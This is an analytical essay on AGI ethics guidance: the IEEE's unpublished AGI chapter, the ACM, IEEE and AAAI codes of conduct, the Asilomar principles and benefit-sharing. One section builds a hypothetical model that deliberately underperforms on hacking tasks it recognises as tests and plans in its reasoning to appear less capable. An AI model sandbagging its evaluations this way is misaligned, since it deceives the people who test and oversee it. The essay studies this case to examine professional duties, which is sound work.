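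Version 2 drew comments from many people and organizations, including Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than a dozen teams of engineering students at the University of Virginia. The initiative published them unedited in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. In January 2018, the engineer Emil Vlad commented on the chapter's advice that dangerous systems should be safe by design. He thought this was sound in theory but pointed out that companies often fail to do it even with the automated systems they already make. He blamed this less on engineers than on the "myopia" of managers, who cite schedule and cost because of pressure from customers and competitors. He proposed legal and economic measures to make companies bear the cost of the accidents they cause.

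Vlad's objection is more serious than the company's, because it would hold even if the committee were right on every technical point. The committee relied on research teams and their employers to choose safety, and it didn't say what to do about an employer who finds safety too slow. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, made a related complaint about version 2 as a whole. He listed industries where self-regulation had ended in disaster, including banking and tobacco, and asked the IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks.

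Commenting on another chapter, Vlad suggested that engineers should make AI as ethically neutral as a knife, which can do good or harm depending entirely on its user. The AGI committee wanted nearly the opposite, which was designs that lead to good outcomes whoever is in charge. Vlad's view suits a tool that does nothing until someone uses it, but is less suited to an agent, which chooses its own means and may do harm that its user never considered.

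### Known reasons and guesses

In the acknowledgements of the First Edition, the initiative thanked the committees on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality), whose chapters it could not include "for timing reasons". It said their work was ongoing and that the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once their review was complete and the IEEE had accepted them.

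Searches for the AGI chapter's title turn up only the drafts of 2016 and 2017. A revised text might exist under another name, but there is no sign of one. The draft is still easy to find, and a 2024 policy submission by IEEE-USA, the society's organisation for members in the United States, links to both version 2 and the First Edition.

Any further explanation is conjecture, but a slow review by busy volunteers fits the evidence at least as well as a quiet rejection. The word "alleged" suggests that the IEEE may have found the subject too speculative. So does the initiative's stated purpose at its launch in April 2016, which according to IEEE was to move beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding the technology. But affective computing was also on the list of future concerns and got a chapter, while extended reality did not, though few people regard it as a threat to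 humanity. Richard Mallah, who co-chaired the AGI committee, also sat on the initiative's executive committee in 2017 and 2019, so the AGI committee was represented among the initiative's leaders.

Timing explains why the chapter was missing in 2019, but it is a much weaker explanation for the chapter's absence in the seven years since. Perhaps the volunteers moved on, or reviewers asked for changes that nobody made.

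### The First Edition's eight principles

The First Edition contains eight general principles for all autonomous and intelligent systems. Such systems would include AGI, although the principles do not name it. Version 2's summary listed five principles, to which the initiative added data agency, effectiveness and competence.

1. **Human rights:** systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
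2. **Well-being:** creators should treat increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
3. **Data agency:** people should be able to access and securely share their data, and keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness:** creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
5. **Transparency:** it should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
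6. **Accountability:** a system should provide an unambiguous rationale for its decisions.
7. **Awareness of misuse:** creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks of systems in operation.
8. **Competence:** creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should have it.

Well-being is the closest match for the "beneficence" in the AGI chapter's title. The initiative observed that a technology can be legal, profitable and safe without contributing to anyone's well-being, and it wanted creators to use widely accepted measures of well-being as their reference point. However, a good measure for judging a system may stop being good once the system is optimized for it. Suppose a company rewards a companion app for how happy its users say they are. The app could raise its score by asking them only on sunny Saturdays. The well-being principle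 does nothing to prevent this kind of wrongly specified objective, which came first on the AGI committee's list of failures.

The principle on misuse mentions "all potential misuses and risks", but in all of its examples the harm begins with a person who misuses the system or is careless with it. The examples are hacked cars, abuse of personal data and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive. The principle recommends that creators design systems to leave few opportunities for misuse and that the public learn about the dangers, perhaps from police officers who hold workshops in schools. The AGI committee was more worried about systems that do harm when everyone involved means well. Vlad had noticed a similar gap in version 2, where the page on misuse barely mentioned safety. The words "in operation" also leave out development and testing, which is when several of the incidents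 of 2026 happened.

The competence principle covers more of what was in the chapter. Under this principle, creators should let operators override a system and build in safeguards, such as a shutdown in risky conditions. Organisations that run a system should write down when an operator may need to overrule it. The initiative also warned that people become less likely to question a system's decisions as they get used to them. That danger has grown as agents take on longer tasks. But all these measures assume that the system is corrigible, which the AGI committee did not take for granted.

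Some of the most relevant advice is in the sections on human rights and accountability. Under human rights, the initiative wrote that systems "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control", but did not explain how to keep a very capable system subordinate. It also advised against giving machines rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future, whereas Artificial General Intelligence Inc. had wanted legal personhood for sapient ones. Under accountability, the initiative said creators should register a system's optimisation goals and reward functions, the quantities it learns to increase. This is practical, because an inspector who read that the hospital scheduler's only goal was a short average wait might foresee that it would turn away complicated patients.

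IEEE volunteers nearly revived the AGI chapter's main advice for institutions, which was to set up review boards. In a later paper for businesses, they promised future papers on review boards and on ways to classify risks.

### The 7000 series

The initiative's standards projects offered another route to official guidance, but its descriptions of the first eleven, P7000 to P7010, do not mention AGI. (The P marks a project that has not yet become a standard.) The projects deal with matters such as privacy, employers' data and "nudges" that influence users' behaviour.

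P7009, on fail-safe design, comes closest to the chapter. Its working group set out to define procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well an autonomous system can fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. This would make the committee's goal that systems should fail gracefully more concrete, since that goal had no scale or test. But Vlad pointed out that stopping is not always safe, since an aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in some reduced mode. A fail-safe mechanism also cannot by itself protect against a system that skilfully pursues the wrong objective, because such a system has not failed in the usual engineering sense and so nothing triggers the mechanism.

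The project on well-being, P7010, did become a standard. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* refers to it as IEEE 7010-2020 and calls it "the first AI ethics standard". The original plan was to identify well-being data that systems should take into account in their programming. Developers who follow such a plan need to be careful, since including a well-being score in a system's objective encourages the trick with the sunny Saturdays.

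Later additions did not necessarily bring the series closer to AGI. Soper (2019), in *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*, pointed the US government to a new project, P7014, on machines that imitate empathy.

### The Global Initiative 2.0

The renewed initiative emphasized safety again. Its planned report on the "Safety First Principle", "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", would urge developers to build safety in from the start instead of only reducing risks afterwards. This resembles the AGI committee's argument against retrofitting. IEEE says on the working group's website that people often misunderstand "safety" when they take the term from reliability engineering and apply it to systems that involve both technology and society.

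As of 2026, IEEE has only announced the report. Its page for the initiative lists the report as future work and does not mention AGI. The page gives more attention to disinformation and sets four goals: explore standards for generative AI and large language models, produce toolkits for industry and government, build a community of "AI Safety Champions", and make the 7000 series better known. The toolkits are meant to promote a "do no harm" philosophy, which is only half of the Belmont Report's definition of beneficence.

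The work on language models could matter most for AGI, even though it does not use the term. The systems that companies now call AGI grew out of these models, so a standard for them could address the chapter's questions about shutdown, transparency and wrongly specified goals.

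## What do professional codes of conduct require of someone building AGI?

Anyone who joins a computing or engineering society agrees to follow its code, so developers had some professional rules even after the IEEE left its AGI chapter out of the First Edition. Of the three relevant codes, the ACM's covers everyone who works in computing, and the IEEE's much shorter Code of Ethics covers its members. The third, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, is for "AI professionals".

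The ACM, IEEE and AAAI codes don't mention AGI or superintelligence. The ACM's code does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although one clause covers machine learning. The IEEE's code mentions "intelligent systems" once, where members promise to improve public understanding of new technologies. AAAI adapted its code from the ACM's in January 2019, mainly by changing "computing professionals" to "AI professionals", and its clause on the risks of machine learning matches the ACM's word for word.

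Someone building AGI therefore has to work out what to do from clauses meant for all kinds of computing. (AAAI kept the ACM's numbering, so "principle 1.2" is the same principle in both codes.)

### Duties that apply to any system

The ACM's code puts the public good above every other consideration, and professionals should use the public good to decide when other principles conflict. The task force that revised the code added a clause saying this in its first draft, in December 2016. It explained in *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the obligation to the public should be "the final arbiter in all professional decisions". IEEE members similarly promise "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

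For a developer of AGI, this means that an employer's wish to build it before a competitor can't justify endangering the public. But a developer who expects AGI to cure diseases could sincerely believe that the public good requires speed, while a colleague believes that it requires stopping. People who commented on the ACM's drafts complained that "the public good" was too vague to mean anything. In Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, the task force replied that a code for a global audience needs a broad term, and that people do share some notion of good. That reply works for bribery but less well for AGI, because informed people disagree about whether building AGI would be good at all.

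Principle 1.2 is to avoid harm, including harm people cause by doing their assigned work well. Those who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Nobody could undo some of the harms that people fear from AGI, such as a permanent loss of control, so the principle's precautions matter more. Professionals should consider everyone their decisions might affect and carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems", meaning behaviour that arises from the whole system without anyone designing it, such as a language model learning to mislead people.

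Professionals must also fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties." The ACM added capabilities to this list only in the final text. The addition is useful for AGI because a model's skill at something, such as breaking into computers, can make it dangerous.

Under the ACM code, professionals have a broad duty to report any signs of risk that might result in harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The first two drafts limited this duty to "serious personal or social harm" at work, but the final version has neither limit. But the ACM cautions that misguided reports can themselves do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully first. IEEE members agree to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and the IEEE code has no similar caution.

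Principle 2.9 mostly concerns computer security, but its closing advice applies well beyond security. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". This advice applies to building a system as well as selling it.

Under principle 3.7, leaders should take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure, for example in travel, government or health care. They should monitor how much people depend on a system, because their responsibilities grow with that dependence. Where no appropriate standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. The first draft was more cautious, stating only that there "may be" such a duty. AGI has few accepted standards, so this duty comes close to an obligation to work on its safety. The weakness is that the duty grows out of society's reliance on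 a system, and by then the system might be hard to withdraw.

### The clause on machine learning

The passage that best fits AGI is in principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems. Professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. A system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed".

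The first draft contained nothing of the kind. ACM's side-by-side comparison of the second and third drafts shows how the wording then developed.

| Version | Systems that call for "extraordinary care" | When to reassess unpredictable risks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 (December 2016) | None named | No rule |
| Draft 2 (2017) | Self-changing systems | "as the system develops" |
| Draft 3 (comments until February 2018) | Self-changing systems | "as the system evolves in use" |
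| Final code (June 2018) | Machine learning systems | "as the system evolves in use" |

Members had been sending the ACM's ethics committee questions about AI for several years, and in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Gotterbarn named AI as one of the fast-moving fields behind the code's revision. But the task force declined requests for explicit principles on AI. It argued in Communications of the ACM that they did not belong in a code for the whole profession, and that duties for particular technologies follow from the general principles. Its example was that under principle 2.5, people who work in AI should analyse in advance the possible effects of "self-mutating code". After the next round of comments it again left out specific technologies, hoping that general language would also cover later inventions, although the final text does mention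 machine learning.

The change from "self-changing" to "machine learning" systems probably helps the code cover language models. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters when training ends, so a company could have argued that its model does not change itself, but it can hardly deny that the model came from machine learning. However, the change also removed the code's only reference to systems that alter themselves, although rapid self-improvement was among the events that the IEEE's AGI committee wanted review boards to watch for.

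The new wording about timing narrows the clause, because a model develops during training but "evolves in use" only after someone starts using it. A developer following the second draft could have felt obliged to reassess a model halfway through training, but that obligation is much harder to find in the final text.

The duty to report risks, however, became stricter. The third draft contained the word "should" 76 times and "must" only three times. The task force explained that if two principles conflict and a professional "must" follow both, that person violates the code whatever they do, whereas "should" leaves room for judgement. In the third draft, professionals "should" report any issue that might result in major risk, but in the final code they "must" report it "to appropriate parties". This is one of the few duties that the ACM states without leaving room for judgement.

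### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose an engineer who belongs to all three societies is testing a new model for an AI company. She finds that it does badly on hacking problems that look like a test, but well on the same problems when they look like ordinary work. In some runs, its written reasoning includes a plan to appear less capable. The company intends to let its own researchers use the model for three months, mainly to write code, and then release it to the public.

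Every code requires her first to report the sign of risk she has found to the people responsible for the model. She also can't sign an evaluation that gives the low hacking score without explaining it. That would breach the ACM's principles on honesty and on objective, credible evaluation, and the IEEE's promise to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data".

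The codes also say fairly clearly that the company must reassess the model's risks frequently or not release it to the public, because nobody can reliably predict those risks. The evidence for any prediction comes from tests that the model handles differently from real work. Repeating the same tests every month would not be enough, even if the company claimed to have complied, because a model that deceived the testers once may deceive them again. A useful reassessment needs another method, such as examining the model's internal workings or disguising the tests better. If the company has no such method, it should not release the model. The code does not specify who decides whether a reassessment is good enough, so in practice the company's managers would decide.

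Whether the code covers internal use is less clear, because that depends on what "deployed" means. The task force described this part of principle 2.5 as advice on how to "manage the release of self-modifying systems", which suggests that it was thinking about release. Principle 3.1 also lists deployment as a late stage in a product's life, after testing and validation. But a company whose researchers rely on a model every day is already using it, and those researchers are users too. The broader reading, which includes internal use, seems more sensible because a deceptive model that writes code for the company could, for instance, leave a flaw in the software used to train its successor. The incidents of 2026 make this ambiguity a serious problem.

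Whichever reading is right, the engineer can still object to the three months of internal use, because the duty to avoid harm applies at every stage. Leaders in particular should make the public good an explicit consideration in research, which the drafts didn't mention, and in testing as well as deployment. But she can use these clauses only to argue her case to her managers, whereas the clause on deployment could have given her a rule to cite.

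The codes give even less guidance on training. The company might respond to her report by training the model further until it passes the tests. This could remove the deception, or it could teach the model to recognise tests more reliably, and the two results may look the same from the outside. Under principle 1.2 she should follow "generally accepted best practices", but AI developers have agreed on few for this situation. None of the codes addresses whether a company may train a model against the test that exposed its deception, or when the company should abandon a model and start again.

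Suppose her manager thanks her for the report but goes ahead as planned. The ACM's principle 1.2 then supports blowing the whistle, but under principle 1.7 she should protect trade secrets, research data and unpublished business strategies, and her evidence may include all three.

The ACM made this conflict harder to resolve in its last revision. Up to the third draft, a professional could break confidentiality when another principle of the code required it, so the duty to report harm could have taken priority. The final text allows an exception only where the information is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, so danger alone is not enough. The engineer could argue that releasing the model without a proper reassessment would violate principle 2.5, which would make her test results evidence of a violation. This argument is good for the release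 but weaker for the months of internal use, when a warning would do the most good, because it's uncertain whether the company is violating anything during that time.

Even when the exception applies, she may disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities", which the ACM does not define. In the European Union, the Commission is an obvious candidate because it enforces the AI Act. Newspapers and researchers at other laboratories probably would not qualify, although the IEEE's AGI committee wanted employees to be free to tell those researchers.

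She could appeal to the public good, which outranks everything else in the code. In one of the ACM's published case studies, a web host called Rogue shelters criminals who spread malicious software and refuses every request to stop. A team of security companies and government organisations writes a worm to destroy the criminals' services. The ACM concludes that the attack can be consistent with the code if the team has tried other approaches and takes precautions to protect Rogue's innocent customers. The case is about breaking into computers, so it doesn't settle a question about trade secrets. Still, if the public good can justify a destructive worm as a last resort, it should be able to justify a confidential report to a regulator.

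Principle 2.3 of the code covers company policies as well as laws. Professionals should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before they break it, and they have to accept responsibility if they do break it. A professional can also refuse to work on a model, because principle 2.6 makes her own ethical judgement "the final guide" to whether to take on an assignment. Refusing is the easiest course to defend under the code, but the company can give the work to somebody else.

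The IEEE's Code of Ethics has no clause on trade secrets, so it supports disclosure more strongly, though it doesn't specify to whom. The engineer belongs to both societies, so she is expected to speak up promptly under one code and to be careful about what she reveals under the other. Neither code can protect her from dismissal or a lawsuit. That protection depends on the law where she works.

Taken together, the codes best support a cautious course, in which the engineer reports the deception in writing, refuses to approve a misleading evaluation, and goes to a competent authority if her managers persist. A conscientious engineer might well do this anyway, but a published code lets her tell her managers it is a professional obligation and not just a personal scruple.

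### Complaints and penalties

If the engineer's managers ignore her, she might consider complaining to one of the societies. She can't complain to the ACM about the company, because the ACM's procedure covers only its members and those of its special interest groups. Her manager may not belong to either. If he does, she should normally submit a complaint about him within 180 days of the violation.

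The chair of the ACM's ethics committee reviews each complaint and can decline to pursue it. The chair and the chief executive may also reject a dispute if another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in it, or if it is the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation. A dispute between an engineer and her employer over a model's safety could easily meet one of these conditions. If the ACM accepts the complaint, it aims to finish its preliminary inquiry within six months, twice the length of the internal trial in the example.

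The ACM can penalize a violation with a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from publishing with it, suspension or expulsion. If the member contests the recommended penalty, the case can go to the ACM's Council, or the ACM may instead offer a hearing before a panel of three. The Council decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred, and at least three-quarters of all its members must vote for any penalty. A sanctioned member can then ask a separate ACM committee to reconsider the finding and the penalty, but must present new material.

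The procedure is also confidential. The ACM expects complainants and witnesses to discuss the matter only with a lawyer or close family, and it may treat a breach as a violation of the code. Filing a complaint could therefore give an engineer who wants to warn the public another reason to stay silent.

Very few people file complaints under the ACM code. According to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, the society had received five to ten a year since 2018, of which two to five were within the code's scope and had enough evidence for an investigation. ACM has nearly 100,000 members, so this is about one complaint a year for every 10,000 to 20,000 members. Complaints about publications are much more common. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports between 36 and 82 new ones in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025. The difference is understandable, since an editor can compare a plagiarised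 paper with the original, but people outside a company may have no evidence of a reckless decision about an AI model.

The totals don't show what the complaints under the code were about, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned a dangerous AI system. In 2023 the ACM considered disclosing more about serious cases, but a law firm warned it of a significant risk of defamation claims. Without published decisions, an engineer with a deceptive model has no precedent to consult, and the meaning of "deployed" remains uncertain.

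AAAI's enforcement process is simpler. Its Executive Council, or a committee the Council appoints, may review a report that a member has violated the code. Penalties include suspension and expulsion under the society's bylaws.

The IEEE's reporting line would be almost useless to the engineer. It covers serious violations of the Code of Ethics, along with subjects such as conference finances, plagiarism and electioneering, but only in connection with IEEE's own business and activities. It expressly refuses reports about members' employers. IEEE advises members who are worried about an employer to find their own counsel or consult the employer, and for her the second option would mean going back to the people who overruled her.

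For matters within its scope, the IEEE can be severe. The Institute (2021), its member publication, reported that people now have five years to report an ethics violation, up from two. Under the bylaws of IEEE (2022), expelling a member takes a two-thirds vote of the directors present. In one case that the society made public, IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023), the board suspended a senior member for five years under the eighth clause of the Code of Ethics, which forbids harassment and bullying. (The IEEE also has a separate Code of Conduct, which governs how people treat one another in its activities.)

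The IEEE used to do much more for engineers who reported dangers. In 1972 three of its members found safety problems in the automatic train control of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. When their supervisor did nothing, they went to senior managers, and BART fired them. They sued, and in 1975 the IEEE's lawyers filed a brief supporting them. The lawyers argued that engineers have an implied duty to practise ethically, so an employer who fires them for doing so acts against public policy. The case ended in a settlement. The IEEE later backed an engineer who had lost her job after trying to fix problems with New York's emergency call system, and another who had found a defect in his company's infant incubators.

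Walter Elden, who tells this history in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, reports that the IEEE ended all such support in 1998 and had not restored it more than twenty years later. Elden edits for a volunteer group that campaigns to restore it, so this is one side's account, but the reporting line's current rules are consistent with it. Like the engineer with the deceptive model, the BART engineers understood a complicated system better than their managers did, and the public would have borne the risk. An AI developer in that position today would probably benefit more from a professional society's legal help than from another clause in its code.

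### How the societies have judged AGI risk

The codes might not mention AGI because of doubts about the danger. AAAI had studied the subject ten years before it adopted its code. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading AI researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the panel split into three groups, on near-term concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical challenges. AAAI had asked the panel to separate myths from realistic worries about the long-term future, and to consider whether it was worth writing guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems.

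In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel's overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design ever more capable successors, and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested explaining to people and organisations how unlikely such radical outcomes were. It also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is close to what the IEEE's committee asked for in 2016.

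The panel had modelled its meeting at Asilomar in California on one held in 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for their own research on recombinant DNA. The AI researchers saw no comparable urgency. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. About five years later, he says, many AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be accelerating, and above all because machine perception was starting to work.

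This history only partly explains AAAI's silence, because the mood Selman described had already shifted by the time AAAI adopted a code in 2019. It seems more likely that AAAI borrowed a text whose drafters had chosen to say little about particular technologies, for reasons unrelated to AGI. The ACM's argument that general principles will cover new inventions is reasonable, and principle 2.5 does cover a deceptive model quite well. But the argument fails when a new technology creates a situation that older software did not, such as a system being dangerous while its makers are still training or testing it.

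BCS (The Chartered Institute for IT), Britain's professional body for computing, argued in a July 2023 open letter with more than 1,300 signatures that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. A few months earlier, other open letters had called for a pause in training the most powerful models and compared the risk of extinction from AI with that from pandemics and nuclear war. BCS wanted professional and technical standards for people who work in AI, supported by a code of conduct. A code can support those standards only if it covers the decisions that matter and someone enforces it, and the experience of the ACM and the IEEE is not encouraging on either point.

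AAAI returned to the question in its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, led by Francesca Rossi, which also surveyed the research community. The survey received 475 responses, about two-thirds from academics and just over half from North America. Among those who answered the questions on AGI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Most (82%) thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations develop it, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to control AGI fully.

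The sample is small and leans towards universities, whereas companies build the most capable models. It also predates the systems of 2026, so the answers about scaling might differ today. The opposition to a halt is the more relevant result for the codes, because a clause requiring developers to stop training a model they could not control would probably have met resistance from many of the people it was meant to bind. In 2026 AAAI's website still has the January 2019 code.

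## What does "for the benefit of all humanity" commit anyone to?

Documents specifically about AGI tend to replace the "public good" of the professional codes with the larger promise that AGI or superintelligence will benefit all of humanity. The promise goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Since then, an IEEE committee, several thousand signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles and the company OpenAI have adopted versions of it. They could agree on it partly because it is vague. Bostrom knew this and wrote that someone would eventually have to turn it into specific requirements that others could verify.

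### From Bostrom to OpenAI

According to *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he argued that if several teams are close to superintelligence and the first to reach it will gain a great deal, each may sacrifice safety to win. Collaboration would ease the pressure, and teams can agree to it most easily early on, while nobody knows who will win. But at that stage few people take the subject seriously enough to sign a formal agreement. Bostrom therefore proposed the common good principle, a moral norm that anyone could adopt at once. Under this norm, people should develop superintelligence only if everyone is to benefit from it, and should let "widely shared ethical ideals" guide the work.

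The principle allows profit. In Bostrom's example, a firm pays its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and distributes anything above that to everyone on Earth. He thought adopting this "windfall clause" would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling.

The IEEE's AGI committee ended its chapter with Bostrom's principle in December 2016, turning a philosopher's suggestion into a candidate recommendation for engineers. About three weeks later, participants at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles, the last of which was a similar norm. The committee ended version 2 of its chapter with Bostrom's principle again in December 2017, and OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018.

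| Text | What it covers | Who should benefit | Which values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Developing superintelligence | "all of humanity" | "widely shared ethical ideals" |
| Asilomar principle 23 (2017) | Developing superintelligence | "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | "widely shared ethical ideals" |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | The effects of AGI, whoever builds it | "all of humanity" | Not specified |

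Under both Bostrom's principle and principle 23, superintelligence should be developed "only" for everyone's benefit, so a team that cannot meet that condition should not develop it. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone. This is more demanding in one way, since ensuring a result is harder than aiming at it, but the mission statement includes no condition under which OpenAI should refrain from building AGI. The mission also applies earlier, because AGI comes before superintelligence.

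The Asilomar participants added "rather than one state or organization", which makes it harder for a company to keep nearly all the benefits and argue that everyone else gains a little. But read literally, the phrase does not rule out a cartel of three companies or limit how much one organisation may keep.

OpenAI left out the shared ideals, so it never had to identify them. It promised instead to avoid uses of AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The clause about power is a useful addition because a company could make everyone richer and still end up able to tell governments what to do.

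### The Asilomar principles

More than 100 researchers and other experts, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, met at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. The organisers had collected proposals from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list, and surveyed the participants before they arrived. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of the same principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), all the participants then voted on each version, and the final list included only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

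The high threshold favoured wording that people could accept for different reasons. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene said the difficulty was making the principles general enough for people to agree on but not "completely empty".

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. The signatories include Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They signed as individuals, so the principles do not bind the companies they led or later founded. California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a 2018 resolution, which also did not bind the companies.

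Five principles cover how to do research and thirteen cover ethics and values. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (principle 5), people should be able to make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values (10), and the prosperity that AI creates should benefit all of humanity (15). Bengio thought sharing prosperity was a matter of safety as well as fairness, because people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society.

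The last five principles concern longer-term issues. Principle 19, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts do not agree on any. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the safety engineering paper that the IEEE's committee cited, replied in effect that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do. He thought they would lose nothing if the worst case never came, which overlooks Weld's point that attention is limited. But the principle has proved right, because a developer who assumed in 2017 that AI would stay narrow would have planned badly for the systems of 2026.

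Under principle 20, people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, because it could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. Principle 21 is more exact, requiring efforts to reduce risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people therefore counts as 8 million deaths, and would justify an enormous effort even though the disaster is unlikely. But nobody can measure the probability. A developer who puts it at one in a million would count 8,000 deaths, and could follow the same principle with a thousandth of the effort.

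Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The participants did not specify the measures. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, since a company might build a model to write ordinary software and then find that it speeds up the company's AI research.

Greene thought the main value of Principle 23, the common good principle, lay in its timing. Most people are happy to say that humanity's most powerful invention should serve everyone, he observed, but they may feel differently once they have the power themselves, so it helps to establish the expectation before anyone has a strong selfish reason to ignore it. One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group expected this to fail, writing that everyone would support the principle in advance but whoever gained the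 lead would be unlikely to share it. OpenAI has since become a test case for whether such a norm can hold once a developer is successful.

### A company that makes the world richer

The principle does not specify whether "for the benefit of" refers to what developers intend, what they can reasonably expect, or what people actually receive. Suppose the world's income is $100 trillion a year and a company's AGI raises it to $150 trillion. The company's few owners receive $40 trillion of the gain as profit. Of the other 8 billion people, 7 billion gain $1,500 a year each, and 1 billion lose $500 each because the AGI now does their work more cheaply.

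If only intention matters, the company complies as long as its founders sincerely meant to help everyone, even if all 8 billion people lost money. Outsiders cannot check what the founders intended, and the founders may not notice when their own motives change. Read this way, the principle requires so little that it is hard to see why anyone would need it.

On the second reading, the company must have had good reason to expect that people would benefit. If only total income counts, the company passes easily, because the total rises by half. But the principle refers to all of humanity, which suggests that each person should expect to gain. The company still passes if nobody can tell beforehand who will lose, because everyone then has a seven-in-eight chance of gaining $1,500 and a one-in-eight chance of losing $500, an average gain of $1,250. It fails if it could have predicted that, for instance,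 translators and call-centre workers would lose, because those people could expect only a loss.

A proper calculation would also include the danger. If the AGI had a 2% chance of killing everyone, many people would refuse to take that risk for $1,250 a year, even if the average outcome in dollars looked favourable.

If actual distribution is what matters, the company fails because a billion people are worse off. It could fix this by paying each of them slightly more than $500 a year, which would cost about $500 billion, or 1.25% of the owners' gain. Everyone would then benefit, though the owners would still have about four-fifths of the new income. That would satisfy Bostrom's wording if any benefit is enough. It is less likely to satisfy principle 23, because a company that takes four-fifths of the gain seems to have developed AGI mainly for one organisation.

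The third reading fits the ordinary meaning of the promise best, but developers cannot use it to decide whether to start, because nobody knows the distribution until after the system exists. A sensible combination would require developers to expect a benefit for everyone before they build, and to commit in advance to making up any shortfall if they are wrong.

### Charity or debt

Kant called beneficence an imperfect duty, meaning that everyone must help others but may largely choose whom to help, when and how much, so no particular person can demand help. If this is all the company owes, it could meet its duty by giving a few billion dollars to malaria research while ignoring the people whose wages it reduced. Greene noticed that in everyday morality, people who call themselves universalists similarly regard a large gift to charity as a matter of personal preference.

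There are several arguments that the company owes more than charity. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, base theirs on risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of a superintelligence that somebody else builds, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which matters most where the victims could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead. (They also caution that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for the good they do to others, could discourage useful experiments.)

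Greene's argument is about ownership. He compares advanced AI to clean air and water, which many people regard as a common endowment and not as the property of whoever claims them first. The 2023 paper *Democratising AI* offers a third argument, based on labour. It describes profit sharing partly as payment for the human work behind AI, because developers train their models on data that people took centuries to produce.

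On any of these arguments the company owes payment and is not just being generous, but who gets paid depends on the argument. Payment for risk or for common ownership would go to everyone, including the girl in Azerbaijan. Payment for labour would favour people whose writing and pictures ended up in the training data, and she might get nothing.

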